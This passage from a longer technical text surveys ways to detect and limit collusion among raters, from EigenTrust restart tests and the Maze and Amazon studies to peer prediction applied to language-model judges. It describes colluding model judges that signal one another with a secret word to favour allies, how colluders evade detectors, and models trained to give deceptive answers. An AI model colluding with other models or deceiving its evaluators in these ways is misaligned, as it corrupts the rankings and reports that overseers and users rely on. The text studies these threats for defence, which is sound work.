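Zhang, Goel and colleagues proposed a test in *Making Eigenvector-Based Reputation Systems Robust to Collusion* (2004) that compares evaluators' weights under different restart probabilities. The test flags evaluators as suspects if their weight drops as restarts become more frequent. A walker who follows the endorsements stays inside a closed colluding group until the next restart, so frequent restarts greatly reduce the group's weight.

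In the earlier example, 20 of 100 judges collude, the honest judges give them 5 per cent of their endorsement, and a restart is equally likely to land on any judge. The table applies the formula for a group's total weight to those colluders and to some alternatives:

| Group of 20 judges | a = 0.05 | a = 0.15 | a = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluders who endorse only one another | 0.590 | 0.377 | 0.284 |
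| The same judges, judging as the others do | 0.058 | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Popular honest judges, who receive half of all endorsement | 0.485 | 0.455 | 0.410 |
| Colluders who send a fifth of their endorsement to outsiders | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

The closed group loses 52 per cent of its weight, whereas the same judges would have gained weight if they had judged honestly. The popular honest judges also lose weight, about 15 per cent. As a approaches 1, every group's weight approaches its share of the restarts, which is 0.2 here, so any group that starts above 0.2 falls towards it. The size of the drop is therefore more informative than its direction.

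Boldi, Santini and Vigna mention in *PageRank as a Function of the Damping Factor* (2005) that this kind of sensitivity had proved useful for detecting link spam. But honest pages can be sensitive too. In *PageRank and rank-reversal dependence on the damping factor* (2012), Son, Christensen and colleagues varied the damping factor on a network of pages from one web domain and found that pages often changed places in the ranking. They traced these reversals to pockets and bottlenecks in the links, which can arise without collusion. Bressan proves in *Ranking Robustly* that on some networks the ranking depends entirely on the damping factor.

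Organisers can penalise suspects by raising the restart probability for those judges alone, so that less of their weight follows their own endorsements. If the walker restarts half the time after visiting one of the 20 colluders, and 15 per cent of the time after visiting anyone else, the closed group's weight falls from 0.377 to 0.153. The penalty does little harm if the suspects were judging as the others do. Their weight would go from 0.073 to 0.077, because the penalty changes where their endorsements go but not how much endorsement they receive. It would, however, harm an honest group that endorses mainly its own members.

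### Patterns in who rates whom

Other detectors examine the ratings themselves. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2007), in *An Empirical Study of Collusion Behavior in the Maze P2P File-Sharing System*, had complete logs of a network that a team at Peking University had built. Maze gave users 1.5 points for every megabyte they uploaded and charged them at most 1 point for every megabyte they downloaded, so two users could both profit by sending files back and forth. The logs covered one month in 2005, with more than 161,000 users and 32 million transfers. Lian and colleagues built four detectors:

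| Detector | What it measures | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Data sent from one user to another, divided by the amount left after removing duplicates | 148 links with a ratio above 10 |
| Pairs | Data two users sent each other, as a share of all their uploads | 73 of 28,000 pairs above one half |
| Spam accounts | Accounts that download from a user, divided by the machines behind them | Mostly between 1 and 2, but up to 7 |
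| Concentration | Largest share of a user's uploads that goes to one machine | 7 heavy uploaders above 0.6 |

Some of the evidence was hard to explain innocently. One user uploaded the same 3-gigabyte DVD image 29 times. In other cases, a user sent files to a cluster of accounts that ran on one machine, downloaded from nobody else and disappeared within a day or two.

The detectors often flagged different suspects. The pair and spam-account detectors had no suspects in common, since spam accounts send nothing back. Among the seven suspected colluders with the most upload traffic, the repetition detector missed six, the spam-account detector missed five and the pair detector missed four. Concentration was the most general measure. The other detectors had already found six of the seven heavy uploaders it flagged.

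This lack of overlap may mean that the detectors catch different kinds of collusion, or that some of their suspects are innocent. Lian and colleagues could not establish anyone's intent, so they had no list of true colluders from which to calculate rates of detection or false alarms. They did find one probable false alarm from the repetition detector, a user they call Ted, who was at the centre of a star of eight suspicious links. Ted was the month's biggest uploader, and the eight recipients had unrelated network addresses. Lian and colleagues trusted him enough to make him one of ten anchors when they ran EigenTrust on the same data.

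### Mutual praise and poor outside ratings

A pair of friends may exchange many files or compliments because they like each other's work. Li, Shen and Sapra (2012), in *Collusion Detection in Reputation Systems for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, try to separate such friends from colluders by also checking what everyone else thinks. Their rule flags two evaluators if both have high reputations and each meets three conditions:

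- the partner rates it often, at least 20 times a year in their data;
- the share of those ratings that are positive is above a threshold;
- the share of positive ratings from everyone else is below another threshold.

Li, Shen and Sapra based the rule on 2.1 million ratings of 97 booksellers on Amazon over a year. A buyer typically rated a given seller once in that time. They searched for buyers who had rated the same seller 20 times or more, and found 18 suspicious sellers and 139 suspicious buyers. They acknowledge that they could not confirm whether any of these buyers or sellers had colluded.

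The Amazon data give little support to the condition about poor outside ratings. One suspicious seller had 21,958 positive ratings and 2,037 negative ones. Only 26 buyers had rated it more than 15 times, and no suspected colluder in the data rated anyone more than 55 times. Even if all 26 had colluded with the seller and given it 55 positive ratings each, about 91 per cent of the ratings from outsiders would still have been positive. Li, Shen and Sapra nevertheless report that, on average, only 1.63 per cent of outsiders' ratings of the suspects were positive, compared with 98.37 per cent of the frequent raters' ratings. The two figures add up to exactly 100, so the first may instead be the share of the frequent raters' ratings that were negative.

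On Amazon, buyers rate sellers but not vice versa, so the researchers looked for mutual ratings on the auction site Overstock. They found suspicious pairs there but no closed groups of three or more, and concluded that such groups are very rare. However, their graph showed a random sample of 500 users, and random sampling is more likely to break up a trio than a pair.

In a simulated network of 200 peers, the rule caught all eight colluders, who worked in four pairs. The test was easy because partners rated each other ten times per round, while an ordinary peer made at most one request. The researchers don't report a false alarm rate, and they left colluding groups of more than two for future work.

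### Social ties and dense clusters

A pattern of ratings can be more or less suspicious depending on the relationships between the people involved. *Leveraging Social Networks to Combat Collusion in Reputation Systems for Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2011), by the same three researchers, presents SocialTrust, which uses friendships and shared interests. On Overstock, where users can list their friends, the researchers found no transactions between people more than four steps apart in the network of friends. About 88 per cent of a user's purchases were in their top three product categories.

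SocialTrust flags frequent high ratings between people with distant ties or few common interests. It also flags frequent high ratings for a close friend with a poor reputation, because buyers rarely return to such sellers. It flags frequent low ratings for someone who sells similar goods, because the rater may be a competitor. It gives these ratings less weight instead of deleting them, which limits the damage if a flag is wrong.

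Among language models, the closest equivalent to a social tie is a shared developer or base model. Organisers often know these ties in advance, but they have no large record of normal behaviour, like Overstock's, to show how much related models usually praise each other.

Pairwise rules miss larger groups whose members spread their praise around. In its survey of earlier detectors, *Rating through Voting* (2012) describes a method by Mukherjee and colleagues that searches for whole groups of fake reviewers on Amazon. The method first finds candidate groups of reviewers who repeatedly appear together, then uses eight indicators to help decide which groups are colluding.

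The equivalent for a panel is to look for a group of judges who endorse one another far more than outsiders endorse them. Checking every possible group is impractical in a large network but easy for 15 judges, who can form fewer than 33,000 groups. With that many groups, though, some will look unusually close by chance.

### Planted items

Unlike those who study marketplaces, organisers of a panel of language models can choose what the judges see, so they can plant comparisons whose right answer they know. To test a judge for favouritism, they could take an answer by a suspected ally, insert a clear fault, such as a contemptuous remark in an otherwise kind reply, and pair the damaged answer with a better one by an outsider. The damaged answer has to keep whatever signal the colluders use to recognise one another, because otherwise a colluding judge will assess it honestly and pass the test.

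The judge should also see an outsider's answer with the same fault. This shows whether the judge is favouring its allies or is bad at spotting that fault in anyone's answer. Roytburg and colleagues used a similar control to separate self-preference from confusion.

Suppose an honest judge chooses the damaged answer 10 per cent of the time and a colluder chooses it 60 per cent. With 20 planted items, organisers could flag any judge who chooses the damaged answer six times or more. They would catch 99.8 per cent of colluders and wrongly flag 1.1 per cent of honest judges. But they would catch only about one in five judges with a milder bias, who choose the damaged answer 20 per cent of the time. Catching 95 per cent of those judges, with about the same rate of false alarms, would take close to 200 items.

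Organisers can plant colluders as well as answers. The greenbeard personas of Chang and colleagues were known colluders on a real panel, so organisers could use the same set-up to measure how many colluders a detector catches. This could not be measured from the Maze and Amazon records.

### Removing judges and recomputing

A different check traces where a score comes from. *Robust PageRank and Locally Computable Spam Detection Features*, by Andersen, Borgs and colleagues, describes spam detectors that examine a page's supporting set, the pages that contribute most to its PageRank. On a panel, organisers can trace a score by removing a judge's verdicts, keeping its answers in the competition, and recalculating the scores.

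In the example with 20 colluders and a restart probability of 0.15, removing all of the colluders' verdicts lowers the group's score from 0.377 to 0.073, which is the part that comes from honest judges and restarts. The ratio of the two scores, 5.2, equals the group's gain factor. For a group that judges as everyone else does, the ratio is 1.

This works best if the organisers remove the whole group at once. If they replaced one colluder's verdicts with an honest judge's, the group's total would fall only to about 0.31, because the other 19 would still endorse the group. Removing one company's models at a time is a sensible start, but it wouldn't remove all of a group whose members come from different companies.

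Scores normally change somewhat when a panel loses judges, so organisers need to compare the change with how far scores usually move when they remove random groups of judges of the same size. They also have to keep the contestants the same. When Chang and colleagues added Claude models to a panel, the models joined as both competitors and judges, so the changes in the scores can't be attributed to their verdicts alone.

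### Correlation left over

Two good judges will give similar ratings because both respond to the quality of the answers. To check whether anything else makes them agree, organisers can subtract estimates of each answer's quality and each judge's usual severity from the ratings, then test whether the remainders are correlated. The dependence-aware models described earlier do a more elaborate version of this while combining the verdicts.

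The right benchmark for the correlation between two judges' remainders can be below zero. If ten judges make independent errors of the same size and the organisers use the panel's average rating as the estimate of quality, the remainders of any two judges will have an expected correlation of −1/9, or about −0.11, because each judge's own error is part of the average being subtracted. With five judges the expected correlation is −0.25, which could hide a true positive link between two judges.

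A positive correlation may also come from good judgement. If the panel as a whole undervalues brief answers and two judges rightly give them credit, those judges' remainders will be correlated. The check becomes more useful when organisers separate the answers by author. Judges who share a taste for brevity are likely to overrate brief answers by any author, whereas colluders are likely to overrate only their own group's answers, or outsiders' answers that happen to carry the group's signal.

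### Why most suspects may be innocent

If collusion is rare, even an accurate detector can flag mostly honest judges. A panel of 15 judges contains 105 pairs. Suppose one pair colludes, and a detector flags 90 per cent of colluding pairs and 5 per cent of honest ones. On average it will flag 0.9 colluding pairs and 5.2 honest ones, so about 15 per cent of the flagged pairs will be colluding.

The same reasoning applies to Maze, where 73 of 28,000 pairs exceeded the threshold for mutual uploads. Even if only one in a thousand honest pairs exchanged files that heavily, about 28 of the 73 would be innocent.

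Requiring pairs to fail a second test as well helps if the two tests make independent mistakes. If the second test is as accurate as the first, the two together would flag an average of 0.81 colluding pairs and 0.26 honest ones in the panel, so about three quarters of the flagged pairs would be colluding. But if half of the honest pairs that fail the first test also fail the second, an average of 2.6 honest pairs would still be flagged, and only 24 per cent of the flagged pairs would be colluding.

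Honest agreement within a model family is likely to cause such repeated failures. Suppose three related models prefer and give blunt advice, but most of their panel dislikes it. The three rate one another's answers highly, while the rest of the panel rates them poorly. Their ratings stay correlated after the organisers subtract the panel's estimate of quality, and their scores fall when their own verdicts are removed. If they mostly endorse one another and hold more weight than their share of the restarts, that weight also falls as restarts become more frequent. Planted items can mislead too, if the inserted fault is a harsh remark that the three consider good advice.

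All of these tests measure what the judges do, so they can't distinguish secret agreement from a sincerely shared opinion. Showing the judges the same fault in an outsider's answer helps separate shared opinion from favouritism, but it can't show whether the favouritism is planned or comes from an unconscious preference for familiar text.

In Maze, an honest group looked untrustworthy. A user called Wayne supplied files to 722 accounts on 614 machines, mostly at his own university. The university's users downloaded 5.6 terabytes from outside but uploaded only 172 gigabytes, so few outsiders had a reason to endorse them. EigenTrust gave Wayne a far lower weight than others with similar uploads. Lian and colleagues found no sign that he was colluding, and their concentration detector did not flag him because his uploads went to so many machines.

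### How colluders escape

EigenTrust gave some of the Maze colluders high weights. One of them, Larry, had sent 29 of his 29.7 gigabytes to partners, but over several links, so the repetition detector flagged none of the links. Sending another 734 kilobytes to Ted, who was an anchor, raised Larry's rank from 1,905th to 334th. Lian and colleagues note that even the colluders the repetition detector caught could have avoided detection by changing a single bit in each copy of a file.

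Colluding evaluators don't always need to praise each other. Adalı, Liu and Magdon-Ismail (2011), in *An Analysis of Optimal Link Bombs*, studied attackers who want to promote one page and can change only their own links. The best attack is for each of them to link only to that page. A detector that looks for pairs who praise each other would miss this attack.

A larger group can hide its mutual praise by spreading it thinly. If each of 20 colluders divides its endorsement equally among the other 19, each partner receives about 5.3 per cent of it, far below a threshold of one half. Searching for dense groups would probably reveal them, so they may also endorse some outsiders. In the table above, the colluders who sent a fifth of their endorsement to outsiders had the same weight at every restart probability, so the restart test would have missed them. Endorsing outsiders reduces their weight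 by nearly half at a restart probability of 0.15, but the remaining 0.2 is still 2.8 times what they would have received by judging as the others do.

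## What can be guaranteed when outcomes are observed

Colluders can endorse one another, but they have much less control over what happens when someone acts on their advice. If honest participants follow a judgement and later learn whether the result was good, they have evidence that mutual praise cannot change. A protocol that uses this evidence can limit the harm colluders do, even when they are the majority, without identifying them.

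### Learning whom to deal with

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Paul Christiano, 2014) models a community of N users over T rounds. Each round pairs two users, who interact only if both agree. If they interact, each receives a payoff between −r and r and learns only their own. If either declines, both receive nothing.

In one of Christiano's examples, Alice can give up 1 unit of value to do Bob a favour, which is worth more than 1 unit to him on average but is sometimes worthless. If Bob reports that he received nothing, the other users can't tell whether he was unlucky, Alice only pretended to help, or Bob is lying.

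The model also covers people choosing films or restaurants, which are treated as always available and receiving no payoff. A judge can take the place of a film. The user decides whether to rely on the judge's verdict, then gains if the verdict proves right and loses if it proves wrong.

Christiano compares each honest group's payoff with a benchmark, the total its members would have earned if they had dealt only with one another. For film-goers, the group includes the films that suit them, so the benchmark is what they would have earned if they had known from the start which films those were. The protocol has to come close to this benchmark without taking the group's membership as an input.

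To do this, it keeps a matrix of probabilities, one for each pair of users, that the pair will interact when they meet. Every probability starts at 1, so at first everybody deals with everybody. After each round, the protocol adjusts each pair's probability P with two numbers between 0 and 1, a cut and a join:

new P = P − cut × P + join × (1 − P)

A cut of 0.25 lowers a probability of 0.8 to 0.6, and a join of 0.25 raises it to 0.85.

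An online learning algorithm chooses the cuts and joins, and revises its choices as payoffs come in. Over the whole run, it does almost as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight. For every possible group, one of these fixed choices joins all pairs inside the group and cuts all pairs that link a member to an outsider.

The bound holds for every honest group at once, even groups with incompatible tastes, because the learning algorithm does almost as well as any fixed adjustment. Suppose a group has earned 600 and its benchmark is 1,000. If the protocol had also applied that group's adjustment in every round, with a strength of 0.25, the group would have earned three quarters of 600 plus a quarter of 1,000, or 700. The algorithm can miss this gain of 100 only if its margin of error is at least 100. The group's shortfall of 400 is four times that gain, so no group's shortfall can be much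 more than four times the margin of error.

The proof also requires that no adjustment could much improve the current round's matrix, but the algorithm chooses nearly the best adjustments to the previous round's matrix. Christiano solves this by making the matrix change slowly, which requires giving every pair some minimum chance of interacting. This step accounts for most of the loss in the final bound.

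The protocol treats all users alike at the start, but it needs no anchors. Symmetric rules based on endorsements can't tell an honest group from a copy made of fake accounts, but honest users can learn from their own payoffs which partners are good for them.

The calculation assumes that both partners gain or lose the same amount. If their results differ but they can pay each other, the one who did better pays half the difference. For example, if Alice loses 1 and Bob gains 3, Bob pays her 2 and both end up with 1. If real payments are impossible, the protocol can use its own digital currency, provided that any two honest users have the same expected payoff when they meet. Users who keep taking favours without returning them run low on currency, and their gains then get little weight in the protocol's calculation of whether a pair should interact.

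### The cost of each dishonest user

Christiano proves that an honest group's expected payoff falls short of its benchmark by at most the order of

r(NT²)^(1/3)

"The order of" means the bound leaves out a constant factor. If k now stands for T/N, the number of rounds per user, the bound becomes rN × k^(2/3). Each additional user, honest or dishonest, therefore adds the order of r × k^(2/3) to the possible loss. Christiano also proves that no protocol can guarantee every group a loss smaller than the order of r√(NT), which is r√k per user. The table compares these losses with k × r, the order of the harm a user could do by causing others to lose r in every round.

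| Rounds per user (k) | Harm without protection | Christiano's bound | Lower bound for any protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10r | 4.6r | 3.2r |
| 1,000 | 1,000r | 100r | 32r |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000r | 10,000r | 1,000r |

At 1,000 rounds per user, the protocol cuts the possible harm to about a tenth. The minimum chance of interacting roughly explains this figure. It is about 0.1 at k = 1,000, so a dishonest user still interacts in at least about a tenth of meetings. If each of those 100 interactions does harm r, the total harm is 100r.

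The proof of the lower bound uses payoffs that depend only on coin tosses. No protocol can earn anything on average from such payoffs, but in hindsight some group will have been lucky in its members' dealings with one another. A protocol can't distinguish this luck from honesty until many rounds have passed, so it must fall short of some group's benchmark.

The bound does not require an honest majority, but it may take a long time to become useful to a small honest group. Suppose a favour costs 1 and is equally likely to be worth 4 or nothing. If the missing constant is 1, the formula guarantees honest users a positive total only after about 4,100 rounds per user when half of the users are honest, and about 262,000 when a quarter are. Halving the honest share makes the wait 64 times as long, because honest users meet each other less often and must absorb losses from more dishonest users.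 Christiano estimates that the current bound requires tens of thousands of interactions per user in plausible settings, and that a better one might reduce this to hundreds.

### What the protocol assumes

The protocol needs verifiable identities, messages that reach everyone and a shared source of random numbers, which cryptographic tools or a trusted central party could provide. It also needs a central computation that uses semidefinite programming, a demanding form of optimisation over matrices. Christiano notes that EigenTrust is much more efficient, though vulnerable to manipulation, and suggests that random walks might one day replace this part of his protocol. Interactions must happen one at a time so that each pair can benefit from all earlier reports.

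Honest users have no incentive to report their payoffs truthfully, since they can gain by understating them a little. If they understate them too much, nobody will want to deal with them. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result on bargaining, implies that no protocol can always provide Christiano's guarantee and also make honesty the best strategy for each user.

The guarantee doesn't discourage fake identities either. Each one can add another r × k^(2/3) to the honest users' loss, so someone who can create identities freely can do unlimited harm. Christiano suggests asking each newcomer for a deposit large enough to cover the damage they might do. Dishonest users can also weaken the bound by inventing interactions among themselves, since T includes those rounds.

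### Influence that a rater has to earn

A simpler approach tracks whether each rater's past contributions made predictions better or worse. Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami introduced it in *The influence limiter* (2007) for systems that recommend items such as books and films. They explain the method and its limits in a 2008 letter, *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*.

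The system predicts how much one person, the target, will like an item. Ratings from other people arrive one after another, and each moves the prediction. When the target later rates the item, each rater gains credit if their rating moved the prediction closer to the target's rating and loses credit if it moved the prediction further away.

The limiter then scales down the rater's influence on the next item so that the most harm the rater could do there is no more than

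past net improvement + c/n

Here n is the number of fake identities the system must withstand, and c is the total harm it will tolerate from all of them. If c is 1 and n is 100, a newcomer can do at most 0.01 of harm. A rater who has reduced the error by 0.30 can risk up to 0.31 on the next item, and if that rater then does 0.31 of harm, the net harm is 0.01. A hundred such identities can therefore do at most 1 unit of net harm, no matter how many items they rate or how few raters are honest.

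The limiter defeats the judge in the earlier example who copied the average on 99 answers and lied about one, because a rating equal to the current prediction doesn't change it and so earns no credit. The limiter also restricts attackers who build up a good record before doing harm, as long as the system measures the harm correctly. For example, the damage from one virus can outweigh the value of 99 good files from the same peer.

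The limiter also ignores some useful ratings from honest newcomers. The information it discards from each honest rater is at most on the order of log(n/c), and Resnick and Sami prove that no equally robust system can avoid a loss of this order in the worst case. When c is 1, preparing for 10,000 fake identities instead of 100 doubles log(n/c). With more fake identities guessing at random, more will have good records by luck. An honest newcomer therefore needs a longer record to stand out, and a system that could withstand unlimited fake identities would have to ignore everybody.

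The guarantee covers only the immediate effect of each rating. An attacker who knows how the system combines ratings could submit a rating that looks harmless but causes the next honest rating to move the prediction the wrong way. The honest rater would then get the blame. Resnick and Sami leave this attack as an open problem.

The limiter's bound on harm doesn't grow with the number of items, whereas Christiano's grows with the number of rounds. Christiano explains that methods with tighter limits on fake identities need the same sources to advise the same person many times, while his protocol works even if two users rarely meet twice. The limiter therefore better suits a panel of 15 judges who each rate thousands of answers.

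### Paying for honest reports

If the outcome is never known, organisers can compare each report with other people's instead. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which pays people according to how well their reports predict someone else's. Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings give an example in *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments* (2007).

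A homeowner hires a plumber who does good work for 75 per cent of customers. If she gets good work, she estimates an 87 per cent chance that the next customer will too, but if she gets bad work, she estimates only 39 per cent. A website pays her $1.54 if she and another customer both report good work, $2.62 if they both report bad work, and nothing if their reports differ.

A customer does best by telling the truth if the other customer is honest. After good work, she expects 0.87 × $1.54, or $1.34, for a positive report and $0.34 for a negative one. After bad work, she expects $1.60 for a negative report and $0.60 for a positive one. But if all customers agree to report bad work every time, each receives $2.62, while honesty pays about $1.40 on average.

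Jurca and Faltings tried to remove this reward for colluding by comparing each report with several others. With four reports, for instance, they can pay $12.37 for a negative report when exactly one of the other three is positive, and $6.29 for a positive report when exactly two are. Unanimous reports earn nothing, and anyone who departs from a unanimous lie earns a tiny amount, so customers no longer gain by all giving the same report.

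What such payments can achieve depends on who colludes and what they can do together. In the table, an arrangement is stable if no member can gain by being the only one to abandon it.

| Colluders | What they can do | What payments can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Agree in advance on one reporting rule for all | Honesty can be the only stable rule |
| Everyone | Give different members different instructions | Some dishonest arrangement is always stable |
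| Some reporters, with the rest honest | Coordinate reports but not share money | Honesty can be best for each colluder whatever the others do, but never if more than half collude |
| One party with many fake identities, with the rest honest | Coordinate reports and keep all the money | The party can earn most by reporting the right number of good and bad experiences |

The limit of one half in the third row is theoretical. In 5,000 randomly generated problems, the cost of the payments began to rise exponentially once they had to deter coalitions of more than about a third of the reporters. With fake identities, a single honest report was usually enough, but costs rose exponentially when the fakes made up more than half of the reporters. The tolerance for fakes is higher because individual fakes may lie as long as their reports add up to the right totals.

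Colluders who learn one another's experiences before reporting are harder to deter. If everyone shares this information, each person knows what the others will report, so the payments cannot make honesty strictly better after both good and bad work.

The payments must also exceed whatever colluders could gain elsewhere by lying. For a company that wants its model at the top of a ranking, that gain could be very large.

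### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied peer prediction to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. They scored one model's answer by how much it helped a second model, the predictor, to predict a third model's answer. If the predictor gives the third model's answer a probability of 0.2 before reading the first model's answer and 0.4 after, the first model's answer scores log(0.4/0.2), or 0.69. The predictor does not need to be able to answer the question itself.

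The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer those with high peer-prediction scores over those with low ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the predictor had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as Llama. In another test, language-model judges did worse than chance at recognising deception by models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

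The guarantees cover the case where one model deceives and the others are honest. Qiu and colleagues therefore tested larger numbers of deceivers among four copies of Llama. With a predictor of 7 billion parameters, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest models, but two or three deceivers scored better. With a much smaller predictor, honest models still scored better when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. The deceivers followed their own instructions without planning their answers together, so a coordinated group might do better.

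How well the scores track correctness also depends on the predictor. In one test, the correlation between scores and the correctness of individual answers was 0.19 with a predictor of half a billion parameters but −0.16 with one of 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several predictors on questions with known answers, so organisers still need an answer key for part of the task.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, instead rewarded judges who mark answers as correct or incorrect. For each pair of judges, they count how often both approve, both reject, or one approves and the other rejects. The reward uses the determinant of this two-by-two table:

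(both approve × both reject) − (only the first approves × only the second approves)

Suppose two judges mark ten answers. They both approve five, both reject three, and disagree on the other two, with each judge approving one. The determinant of this table of counts is 5 × 3 − 1 × 1, or 14. The reward multiplies the determinants from two separate batches, so two such batches give 196. A judge that approves everything gets zero, even if the other judge always agrees, because the determinant is zero when a judge never rejects an answer.

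Reversing every verdict pays as well as honesty, because each determinant becomes −14 and the product is still 196. Agreement weighting has the same ambiguity. Chen and colleagues restrict the judges to behaviour close to a starting point assumed to be honest, which avoids the problem if the assumption is correct.

Their guarantee also depends on the judges evaluating answers independently. Greenbeards could approve every answer that contains a secret word and reject the rest. If five of the ten answers in each batch contained the word, the determinant for a pair of greenbeards would be 25 and their reward 625, more than three times that of the honest judges in the example.

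Chen and colleagues report accuracy gains of more than 10 per cent over earlier methods on tests including GPQA. But the final verdict is a majority vote, so shared errors can still make it wrong.

*Theorist Toolbox*, a 2026 paper on AI tools for economic theory, describes a more basic failure in a peer-prediction scheme that one of its tools tried to design for honest grading. The tool's own reviewer rejected the scheme, which compared each grader's report with a number constructed to be independent of what that grader had observed. The observation couldn't help predict the number, so giving the same grade every time paid at least as well as grading honestly.

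### Which tasks supply outcomes

In some evaluation tasks, the outcome is known almost immediately. A program passes its tests or fails them, a proof checker accepts or rejects a formal proof, and a downloader can open a file to see whether it is fake. Forecasts take longer to check, but events eventually show which were right. These checks can miss errors, since a program may pass its tests and still contain a fault. In other tasks, the outcome may never be known, as with many of the scientific criticisms in Prost's simulations.

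Organisers don't need an outcome for every judgement. If they check a random tenth, and judges can't tell which ones, the expected harm across all judgements is ten times the expected harm on those checked. An influence limiter that limits harm on the checked judgements to c therefore limits expected total harm to 10c. Planted items can serve the same purpose if colluders can't recognise them. If organisers check only the easy questions, colluders can answer those honestly and lie on the rest.

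Judgments of kindness have no such outcome to be checked against. Someone who receives advice can report a month later whether it helped, but people may also report that flattery helped. Peer prediction is unlikely to make up for the missing outcome. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, the average scores for different topics had a correlation with accuracy of 0.80 in mathematics but only 0.02 in the humanities, even though those questions had known answers.

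A panel could instead use a person's later verdict as the outcome, just as the influence limiter uses the target's own rating. Colluders could then do only limited harm to predictions of what that person considers kind. If the person mistakes flattery for kindness, judges will gain influence by predicting that mistake.
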